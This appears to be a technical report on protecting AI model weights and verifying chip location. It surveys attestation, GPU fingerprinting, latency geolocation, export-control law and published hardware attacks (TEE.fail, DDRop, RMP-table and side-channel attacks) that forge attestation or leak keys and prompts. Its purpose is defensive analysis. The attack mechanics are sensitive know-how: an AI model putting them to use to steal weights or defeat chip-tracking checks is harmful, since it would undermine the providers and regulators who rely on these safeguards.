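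These proposals for whole clusters are largely untested. An early prototype measures only power use. The strongest versions need a new processor beside each accelerator and an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. Versions that use existing CPUs and GPUs could be ready sooner, but they produce evidence only about jobs the developer chooses to record, so a developer could give an auditor a perfect record of one model and train another on machines that keep no records.

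## Tying a report to one physical machine in a known place

Training records, like key release and admission checks, depend on the device that signed a report also being the device that does the work. By itself, a valid report shows only that some genuine device signed the verifier's nonce, and an intruder's machine may have relayed the nonce to that device.

For CPU reports, the KMS prevents most of the harm by encrypting its reply with the public key in the report. But a GPU report reaches the verifier through the VM that uses the GPU, so the verifier has to trust that VM to have requested the report from the right GPU.

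### A GPU report from another computer

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted an Intel signing key from a server, using a method described in the next section. With that key, they could sign a TDX quote for an ordinary, unprotected program, and a verifier would accept the program as a confidential VM.

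The fake VM also needed a GPU report, so the team took one from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as local. The team attacked dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running containers in TDX machines. Two applications, a notebook server for running code and a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this worked because nothing in NVIDIA's reports tied them to the VM using the GPU. A real confidential VM checks the GPU over its own encrypted session, so it knows which GPU it has. The researchers told SecurityWeek that these VMs are the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system, but a fake VM can skip the check or lie about it.

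Putting the VM's public key into the nonce wouldn't fix this, because an attacker who controls a GPU can have it sign any nonce. The report would have to identify the encrypted session between the GPU and its VM. Even then, a valid GPU report couldn't make up for a doubtful CPU report, because the GPU doesn't check the VM. An attacker could install a genuine GPU in the server that runs the fake VM and open a session normally.

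A provider that buys NVIDIA systems should ask whether a report identifies the session it belongs to, and test the answer by presenting a report from a second server. If the provider recorded each server's GPUs at enrolment, it can already reject a report from a different server. A customer who rents machines usually has no such record and needs someone else to vouch for the machines.

### Who vouches for the processor

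Even a forged TDX quote identifies the CPU that its signing key came from, because the forger can't change Intel's certificate for that key. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can invent any measurements, but the quote will still point to that server's CPU. A verifier can therefore check whether anyone trustworthy has confirmed that the CPU is in a secure building.

Chuang and colleagues suggest the strictest version of this check, releasing secrets only to CPUs on an approved list. An AI company that owns its servers can make the list itself when it enrols them. Google's registry of its TDX hosts is a similar list, but the customer has to trust Google to keep it accurate. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began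 to do so. One of them, Secret Network, lets machines on Azure join without manual approval because Microsoft's certificate shows where they are. Other machines must be on a list or be approved by a vote.

If someone extracts a key from a CPU on the list, the verifier will accept quotes forged with that key until the provider finds out and removes the CPU's entry. The provider therefore depends on the guards at the data centre as much as on the list.

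Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets any operator publish the same kind of information in a standard form. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. A tool reads the server's platform instance identity, a number of 16 or 32 bytes that Intel's certificate also contains.
2. The operator, or a company acting for it, signs a statement that links this number to an owner's name, preferably a domain name.
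3. The verifier checks the signature and the dates, and compares the number with the one in the server's attestation evidence.
4. If they match exactly, the verifier adds the owner's name to its result, and the relying party decides whether to accept that owner.

The signer can write any owner's name in the statement, so the relying party has to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept. Intel's format leaves this decision to users. The endorsement contains only the owner's name, and a cloud company may own servers in dozens of countries, so a customer who cares which building or country the machine is in needs further evidence.

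The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Suppose a hosting company endorses a server in June 2026 and keeps the tool's default lifetime of five years. If a thief steals the server in 2028, the endorsement will still name the hosting company until June 2031. The company can revoke the certificate behind its signature, but this cancels every endorsement signed under that certificate, so it should use a separate certificate for each small batch of servers. If the company sells the server instead, it can first run a factory reset, which gives the server a new identity number that no old endorsement matches. Shorter endorsement lifetimes help in both cases.

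In July 2026 Intel's engineers published the current version as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires in January 2027 unless renewed. Intel has also released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements. Earlier in the year, *Physical integrity*, by an engineer at Ritual, had named missing tools as one obstacle to adoption. The other was that operators have to distribute endorsements separately from quotes, and may wait for a planned version that puts them inside the quote. AMD had announced no equivalent.

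The operator may be unable or unwilling to sign anything. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes Phala and Nillion, began with human witnesses who confirm that a provider controls a specific piece of hardware. Users then have to trust the witnesses, and the hardware can move after the witnesses leave. Inspecting every CPU in a large fleet this way would also be very slow. In the first half of 2026, human witnessing was the only working level of the scheme. The alliance's website could check quotes, but the public could not search its promised register of hardware.

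Proof of Cloud's planned second level comes from a research paper on data centre execution assurance, meaning evidence that a TEE is running inside a cloud company's guarded premises. The method combines the CPU's report with one from a TPM and is meant to work even if the cloud's hypervisor is malicious. An attacker's server at home has no TPM that the data centre recognises. But the two reports have to be linked carefully, or an attacker could rent a VM in the cloud and borrow its TPM's report, just as Chuang and colleagues borrowed a GPU's.

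| Remedy | Who vouches for the machine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own list of CPUs | The provider's enrolment staff | In use |
| Cloud company's registry or certificate | The cloud company | In use |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The owner, or a company that signs for it | Tools available, format still a draft in July 2026 |
| Proof of Cloud, level 1 | Human witnesses | Working on a small scale in early 2026 |
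| Execution assurance | Whoever certifies the TPM | Planned as Proof of Cloud's level 2, not deployed in early 2026 |

### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Someone who rents a GPU from a small reseller often gets no attestation report. Consumer graphics cards don't support attestation, and the reseller may not give customers access to it on other cards. The customer can still run a program that measures how long it takes to reach different parts of the chip. These times vary slightly with the chip's layout and small manufacturing differences, and their pattern can serve as a device fingerprint. A physically unclonable function uses similar variations but keeps the result inside the chip as a key, whereas anyone who can run a program on the GPU can measure its timing fingerprint.

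DRAWNAPART, a 2022 technique, used timing to help websites recognise visitors' devices, even when their GPUs were the same model. SAGE, from 2023, uses timing to check what code a GPU is running rather than to identify the GPU. The GPU computes a checksum over its own code, and altered code takes measurably longer to give the right answer.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested fingerprinting on five rented cloud GPUs in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, which share its memory. The test program makes them take turns reading from chosen memory locations and counts the clock cycles for each read. This produces a table with one row per processor and one column per location.

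| Question | GPUs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fingerprint stay the same? | One RTX 5090, for six hours at full load | Typical variation of 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of a read |
| Can it separate two GPUs? | One RTX 5090 and one RTX PRO 6000 | The right GPU for all 358 processors |
| Does it reveal the product? | One V100, one H200 and one B200 | A different memory layout for each |

The perfect score in the second row is weak evidence that the method can identify a particular GPU. The 358 processors belong to only two GPUs of different models, which a verifier could tell apart by counting processors, since one has 170 and the other 188. A provider with thousands of B200s needs to tell one B200 from another, and the study didn't test two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that such GPUs can be told apart. Six hours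 is also a short time to test an identity that should survive restarts, driver updates and years of ageing.

The product check is more useful now. On the B200, the processors fall into two groups of 74, one on each of the package's two dies, and reading from the other die takes 30 cycles longer. The H200 has two groups of 66 with a similar delay, and the V100 has no such division. A customer who pays for a B200 could therefore tell if a reseller supplied an H200, provided the reseller hadn't tampered with the measurements.

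The main weakness of timing fingerprints is that the reseller can fake them by running the same test program, saving the table of timings and submitting it later from a different machine. Alpay and Alpay's certificate includes hashes of the program and the results, but these only show that nobody changed the results after hashing them. Without a secret key in the GPU, nothing proves that the GPU produced the numbers. Alpay and Alpay call confidential-computing attestation the stronger method where the hardware supports it.

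Large fleets also create a statistical problem. Suppose a fingerprint wrongly matches two different GPUs once in 10,000 comparisons, and a provider has enrolled 100,000 GPUs. If the provider compares an unknown GPU with every entry, it should expect

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

false matches. A GPU that isn't in the list at all would match at least one entry more than 99.99% of the time. But if the GPU first claims to be a particular entry and the provider compares it only with that one, the chance of a false match is 1 in 10,000. Fingerprints are therefore better for checking a claimed identity than for searching. For example, a provider could use one as a second check on a GPU that has already signed with its key, in case someone has copied the key to another machine.

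Showing that the error rate is as low as 1 in 10,000 would take a much larger test. If a test finds no errors in *n* independent comparisons, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so the test would need about 30,000 comparisons without an error. Comparing every pair among about 250 GPUs of one model would give that many, but pairs that share a GPU aren't fully independent, so a careful test would use more GPUs.

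### Locating a machine by response time

An endorsement identifies a machine's owner, and a fingerprint may help to recognise the machine, but neither shows where it is. Satellite positioning works poorly inside buildings, and its signals are easy to fake. An internet address reveals little about location if the operator can route traffic through another country. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the US think tank IAPS, concluded that measuring delay was the most promising method.

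Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. In one millisecond a signal can therefore go out 100 km and return. If a server at a known place, called a landmark, gets a reply after *t* milliseconds, the machine that replied can be at most

distance = 100 km × *t*

away. The true distance is usually shorter because cables bend and equipment adds delay.

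Suppose a GPU should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore receives the GPU's reply in 2 milliseconds. The GPU must then be within 200 km of the landmark. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds, so the GPU isn't in China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the same reasoning and reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA H100s.

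A slow reply proves much less, because a GPU that takes 50 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 5,000 km of the landmark, which includes both Johor and most of China. The network may have been busy, or the operator may have added a delay on purpose. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only make replies slower. If every reply is slow, someone has to investigate.

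The landmark can't simply time an ordinary attestation report. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about a second to produce reports from a CPU and a GPU, and one second allows a distance of 100,000 km, while no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. A practical test would do the slow work first:

1. The GPU proves its identity with its attestation key and agrees on a temporary secret with the landmark.
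2. The landmark sends a random number and starts a clock.
3. The GPU combines the number with the secret in a fast calculation and returns the answer.
4. The landmark checks the answer and works out the greatest possible distance from the time.

Each millisecond the GPU spends on step 3 loosens the limit by 100 km. The landmark could subtract the expected calculation time, but an attacker who found a faster way to do the calculation could then make the GPU appear closer than it was.

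The temporary secret has to stay inside the GPU. If the host's software can read it, a smuggler can take the GPU to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer with a copy of the secret in Johor. The cheap computer will answer the landmark in 2 milliseconds, and the GPU will appear to still be in Malaysia. If the secret can't leave the GPU, the computer in Johor can only forward the landmark's question to Shenzhen, and the extra distance makes the reply late.

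Alpay and Alpay's location tests show how well delay can locate a machine and why the location of the key matters. In one test, a machine supposed to be in Sofia could be placed only within 3,168 km of the nearest useful landmark. This ruled out nine cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. For the B200, the researchers used 169 volunteer-run measurement devices around the world. One reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location, and the researchers discarded it. The others placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest device measured a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km away. For the V100, whose nearest landmark was farther away, the result was 270 km.

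But in the B200 test the reply came from an open network port, which the host's network software could answer without involving the GPU, so the test located only whatever was answering at that internet address. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint ties this location to the GPU. That would require the fingerprint to be part of the timed reply, but measuring a full table on a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds. Without that link, a dishonest host could answer the network test in one city and measure the GPU in another.

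The landmarks need protection too, because a landmark that reports false times can make a machine seem closer than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks may be enough to cover the world with good accuracy. It also quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who thinks NVIDIA could add location verification with a modest firmware update.

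Even with good landmarks, delay is better at identifying a machine's country than its building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to show that a GPU is in Malaysia and not in China. An AI company worried about a technician with a probe needs to know whether the GPU is in its locked cage or in a laboratory across the road. Delay measured from another site can't distinguish the two, so the company still needs its enrolment records and the guards.

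### NVIDIA's location software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that NVIDIA had built software that could indicate which country a GPU was in. The software used the GPU's confidential-computing features and was to be an optional update for customers.

The location check is now part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. When NVIDIA announced the service's general availability in May 2026, it described it mainly as a way to find overheating, faulty or idle GPUs. The service also checks each supported GPU's attestation report every day. The agent can't change the server's settings, and owners can inspect what it sends because it is open source.

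NVIDIA didn't explain in May how the service would establish a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays. For a buyer or regulator, it matters whether the GPU's own key protects the timed reply. If only the agent on the host protects it, an operator who controls the host could have another computer answer instead.

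On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying this would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Operators will be able to show the identity and location of their GPUs when the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, audits them. More than 100,000 GPUs already use the service. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA gave no starting date, list of GPU models or penalty for companies that refuse.

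The choice of models matters because the service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It can monitor the older Hopper GPUs, the H100 and H200, but can't check the attestation reports they are able to produce. Smuggled H200s would therefore face a weaker check than smuggled B200s.

Any operator can also switch the agent off or never install it. The service can then show that a GPU has stopped reporting, but not where it went. NVIDIA or the government can notice a GPU that never reported only by comparing the service's records with the list of GPUs NVIDIA shipped. NVIDIA says it will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

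### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind by law. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it hasn't yet passed this one, so the Chip Security Act isn't yet law.

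The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips, so that officials can find out whether someone has diverted them to countries such as China. Under the committee's version, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The Act doesn't necessarily require tracking, though supporters often describe it as a tracking law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists data centre inspections, company statements and response-time tests among the options. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the department could accept companies' existing security practices, and could waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

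Supporters of the Act argue that smuggling is already happening on a large scale and existing controls haven't stopped it. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Supporters also point to a congressional report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used restricted NVIDIA chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Act would require chip makers to report credible signs of diversion, which they might otherwise have little reason to look for.

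The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is now much weaker. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. NVIDIA has since announced that it will require its own location software abroad. "Untested" is still fair in one respect, because a system that works with honest operators may fail against a state that wants to deceive it. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

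NVIDIA has also campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the Act forbids them. But the clause it quotes only says that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting where a chip will work). A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. A location test needs neither feature, since the chip only has to reply to a query from a landmark.

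A harder problem for the Act is that a Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. The GPU will pass every location test because it hasn't moved. Separate rules have to cover remote access. The Commerce Department introduced one in November 2026 that limits Chinese companies' remote access to large clusters. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package, also has provisions on remote access.

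The Act may also be too weak if the department relies on inspections. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date could rearrange the racks beforehand. An inspector can get better evidence than serial numbers by disconnecting the server from the network and then having each GPU sign a fresh nonce. Disconnecting the server prevents it from forwarding the nonce to a GPU somewhere else.

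## How attackers have broken or forged attestation

Key release, admission to a training run and location checks all rely on the assumption that a signed report is true. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least a dozen attacks that undermine this assumption on Intel and AMD processors. Some steal the key that signs reports, so the attacker can write any report. Others make genuine hardware sign a false measurement, and a KMS that accepts it will send the weights' decryption key to a malicious VM. The rest take secrets from a VM that passed attestation with a true report.

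To choose its defences, a provider mainly needs to know what access each attack requires. Some attacks require brief physical access to the server, most require control of its host software, and attacks on GPU memory may require only permission to run a program.

### What encrypted memory gives away

Someone with physical access to a machine can reach the connections that carry data between its processor and memory modules, so Intel and AMD encrypt a confidential VM's data before it leaves the processor. An attacker who places an interposer, a circuit board, between the processor and a memory module sees only encrypted data. But two weaknesses in the encryption make that data useful to the attacker.

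One weakness is that the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same memory location always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose a program uses one location to record in turn whether each of four users may log in, and writes yes, no, no, yes. Someone watching the memory traffic might see 7F, C2, C2, 7F. They can't decrypt these values, but they can tell that the first and fourth users got the same answer. If they know that the first user was allowed in, they know all four answers. By collecting more known values, an attacker can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values without the key.

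The other weakness is missing freshness, meaning the processor doesn't check whether the value it reads from memory is the latest one it wrote there. Suppose a location holds 7F, which decrypts to "admit the user", and the program changes it to C2, which decrypts to "refuse". If an attacker stops the change from reaching the memory module, the processor later reads 7F, decrypts it without an error and lets the user in. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

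Intel accepted these weaknesses so that it could support more encrypted memory. Its older technology, SGX, protects a single program (an enclave) instead of a whole VM. The first version, for PCs, didn't use deterministic encryption but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. The server version supports up to 1 TB. Wilke, whose dissertation at the University of Lübeck examined SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, also criticises the trend towards deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness.

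### Four attacks with an interposer

| Attack | Made public | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Watches the traffic |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects reads and writes |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches the traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes |

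In all four attacks, the attacker also controls the server's software.

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Intel says that WireTap builds a dictionary of encrypted values, and that both WireTap and Battering RAM can expose SGX attestation keys. Among Intel processors, both attacks applied to third-generation Xeons.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses only after start-up, when the usual checks for such tampering have ended (Keysight, 2025). On Intel it gave the researchers free access to the memory of SGX enclaves, and on AMD it let them falsify SEV-SNP attestation.

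Both attacks targeted DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, so replacing old servers does not solve the problem. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks uneconomic, which is hard at that price when the target is a model that cost far more to train.

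### How TEE.fail took an Intel signing key

The researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation keys. The data of the Intel enclave that uses this key passes through the same deterministically encrypted memory as other enclaves' data.

To sign something, the enclave picks a secret random number *k* that it never uses again. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

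*s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d*

where *h* comes from the hash of the signed message and *d* is the private key. An outsider knows *s*, *h* and *r* but neither *k* nor *d*, and one equation isn't enough to find two unknown numbers.

The signing code processes *k* in small pieces, and each piece determines which entry the code takes from a small table. Chuang and colleagues recognised the entries by their repeated encrypted values, and so learned *k* by watching a single signature. In a toy example with *s* = 14, *k* = 5, *h* = 10 and *r* = 3, the equation becomes 70 = 10 + 3 × *d*, so the private key *d* is 20. Real signatures use enormous numbers and keep only remainders.

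The researchers used the stolen key to approve an attestation key of their own, then signed false TDX and SGX reports with it. The server they attacked had every available update, so Intel's verification rated it "UpToDate", the best status. A verifier that requires current firmware would therefore have accepted the false reports. The researchers also passed off a borrowed GPU report as their own.

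The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation at the time. The VM had AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but this didn't protect the keys because the interposer reads the memory connection directly. The researchers didn't report extracting AMD's own attestation key, which is in a separate security processor.

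Secret Network, a blockchain system, shares one master key among all its machines. The researchers obtained that key by attacking a single machine, without forging an attestation report. An AI provider that sends the same data key to 500 servers has the same weakness, since a thief needs to reach only the least guarded server.

### DDRop

DDRop was the first attack to alter what happens in DDR5 memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Earlier attacks on DDR5 could only observe it. DDRop's interposer is a small board that takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice.

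De Meulemeester and colleagues corrupted the tables that keep VMs apart on Intel's TDX by discarding writes. They used this to attack a victim's VM and to disguise one of their own.

TDX has a debug mode that lets the host read a VM's memory. The researchers switched a victim's VM into this mode, copied its memory and then restored the original settings, so the VM's attestation status didn't change. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven works is more than 99%.

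The researchers also started a malicious VM and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted VM. Intel's code then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents the attack on another customer's VM but not the forged measurement. It is worth turning on, but it doesn't protect weights from DDRop, because a VM with a forged measurement can still get the decryption key from the KMS.

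DDRop also affects SGX on servers and AMD's SEV-SNP, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited.

### Why Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix these flaws in current processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it will provide no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gives the same answer to a report from the KU Leuven group. Intel also says TEE.fail doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies responded to DDRop the same way.

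They reason that server processors belong in data centres, where the operator is responsible for physical security. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes the low-level instructions inside a processor, can't alter how the chip encrypts memory. A real fix would need new hardware, and checking freshness across a terabyte of memory would take extra storage and time.

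The researchers reply that many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker could reach a motherboard. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during shipping and access compelled by law enforcement. They also point out that DDRop needs only one brief visit to the machine, after which the attacker can do everything in software.

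The companies did publish this exclusion years before the attacks, and an AI company that guards its own buildings can reasonably accept it. The researchers' argument is stronger for rented servers, because the cloud company's technicians can open them, and TDX and SEV-SNP don't reliably stop attacks by people with that access.

### The table behind AMD's confidential VMs

The other processor attacks need no physical access, but the attacker must control the hypervisor and sometimes the UEFI firmware. Confidential VMs are supposed to withstand such an attacker, so AMD has treated most of these attacks as flaws to fix.

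Five of them exploit the way AMD's security processor manages shared memory. Encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from rearranging a VM's memory. Suppose one page of memory holds code that checks a password, and another holds code that always returns "correct". An attacker who controls the hypervisor could swap the two pages and log in without decrypting either.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table (RMP), which records who owns each page and where it belongs. The processor checks the table before allowing an access. Each 4 KiB page needs a 16-byte entry, so a server with 4 TiB of memory needs a 16 GiB table. That is too big to fit on the chip, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory and uses some of its entries to protect the table itself.

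This leaves a gap at start-up, because the table can't protect itself before it exists (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025, *RMPocalypse*). AMD relies on its security processor to cover this gap. The processor checks the server's settings, blocks other parts from writing to the table and fills in the first entries. But it reaches memory through the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that the rest of the chip also uses, and software that AMD doesn't trust can change some of that network's settings.

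| Attack | Tested on | Attacker controls | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | The host can write to the table while the security processor is setting it up |
| Fabricked | EPYC server processors | Hypervisor and UEFI | The security processor's writes never reach the table |
| Mior | Zen 5 | Hypervisor, UEFI and an add-in device | The writes go to the device, which returns them correctly when the security processor checks |
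| BREAKFAST | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | The security processor changes protected settings for the host |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | The security processor and the main cores see different data at the same address |

RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all corrupt the table during start-up. Corrupting a single entry can be enough, because that entry may protect the rest of the table. BREAKFAST and Staleus attack the security processor after it has set up the table correctly.

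*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, calls its method a "confused deputy" attack. The hypervisor lacks permission to change certain settings on the chip, but it can have the security processor perform routine memory operations. By changing which part of the chip a given address leads to, the hypervisor makes one of these operations change a protected setting instead. The researchers used this to remove the protection that keeps add-in devices out of VMs' memory.

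*STALEUS*, by Schlüter and Shinde, describes an attack of the same name that resembles DDRop but needs no circuit board. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and normally every part of the chip sees the newest copy. A malicious hypervisor can make the security processor skip the caches, so it works with old data or has its own changes overwritten.

In all five attacks, the researchers turned on debugging for a protected VM and could then read its memory. They also reported forging attestation in every attack except Staleus. In Mior, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, so AMD's security processor signed reports describing the harmless software. In Staleus, they could insert code into a VM that had passed attestation and bias the random numbers its kernel produced, which the VM uses to make keys.

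These attacks are also reliable. Mior's debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), and it worked with Ciphertext Hiding on. BREAKFAST succeeded every time and takes 1 to 25 milliseconds.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and reports of BREAKFAST and Staleus followed in September. Mior has a separate cause and works even on firmware from before the Fabricked fix. So AMD has been closing individual routes into the same weakness. Giersfeld and colleagues recommend broader changes, such as having the security processor use its highest privileges only for operations that need them.

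Nobody has published an equivalent attack on Intel, but that alone isn't a good reason for an AI company to choose Intel over AMD. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel first and gave up because its method of checking the internal network is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes much of the relevant code, which helped them find the flaws.

A provider that owns its servers has some extra protection against Fabricked and Mior. Both need altered UEFI firmware, which properly enforced secure boot would refuse and the host's TPM record could reveal. A customer who rents a single VM normally can't check the host's secure boot status or TPM record. These host checks don't stop BREAKFAST or Staleus if an intruder takes over the hypervisor after a clean boot.

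### StackWarp and Skyfall

Two more AMD attacks leave the ownership table alone and take advantage of hardware that the host and a VM share.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in January 2026, in which a host program targets a VM running on the same processor core. Simultaneous multithreading lets one core run two programs at once. The researchers found an undocumented setting that the host program can change to shift the VM's stack pointer, which the VM's programs use to find their data and the place to return to after each step. They recovered a private key, bypassed a password check for remote login and gained full control inside a VM. The VM's launch measurement stays correct because the attack happens after launch.

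AMD rated StackWarp medium severity, with a score of 4.6, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). That seems low for an AI provider, since full control inside the VM gives an attacker access to the decrypted weights. Zhang suggests turning off multithreading for especially sensitive VMs until operators have installed the fix. A verifier can help enforce this, because AMD's attestation report includes the VM's policy on multithreading.

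The Skyfall attack, disclosed in November 2026, exploits a cache shared by the host and VM. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, some of the VM's data stays in the cache. The hypervisor can then read that data through a variant of the Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws first disclosed in July 2025. *SKYFALL* partly attributes the leak to gaps in AMD's earlier fixes.

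The team recovered a disk-encryption key, though only after changing the test VM's kernel to pause at the right moment. A real attacker can't change an approved kernel without changing its measurement. The researchers say a hypervisor could instead pause the VM using a known technique, but they didn't do this in the disk-key test.

### How Intel VMs revealed users' prompts

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) shows that a host can learn what users ask a model, without decrypting anything, by tracking which parts of memory a TDX VM uses, in blocks as small as 64 bytes. The host can observe this because it shares caches and other hardware with the VM.

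Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each word or part of a word in a table and replaces it with a number. Suppose the table entry for "heart" is in block 12 and the entry for "attack" is in block 845. A host that sees the VM use block 12 and then block 845 can infer that the user wrote "heart attack", even though the words stay encrypted.

Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts for the open-weight models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Their tests included credit card details and US Social Security numbers. The attack worked on all three generations of Intel processor they tried: Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. GPU confidential computing doesn't prevent it, because the tokeniser runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything.

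This method threatens services that promise users that even the cloud company can't read their prompts. The researchers didn't recover model weights. Weights are also less exposed to this method, because a loader copies them in the same order whatever their values are. In November 2025, the team warned Intel and companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

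Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says the research reveals no new vulnerability in AMD products and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues tested only Intel, but other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's confidential VMs.

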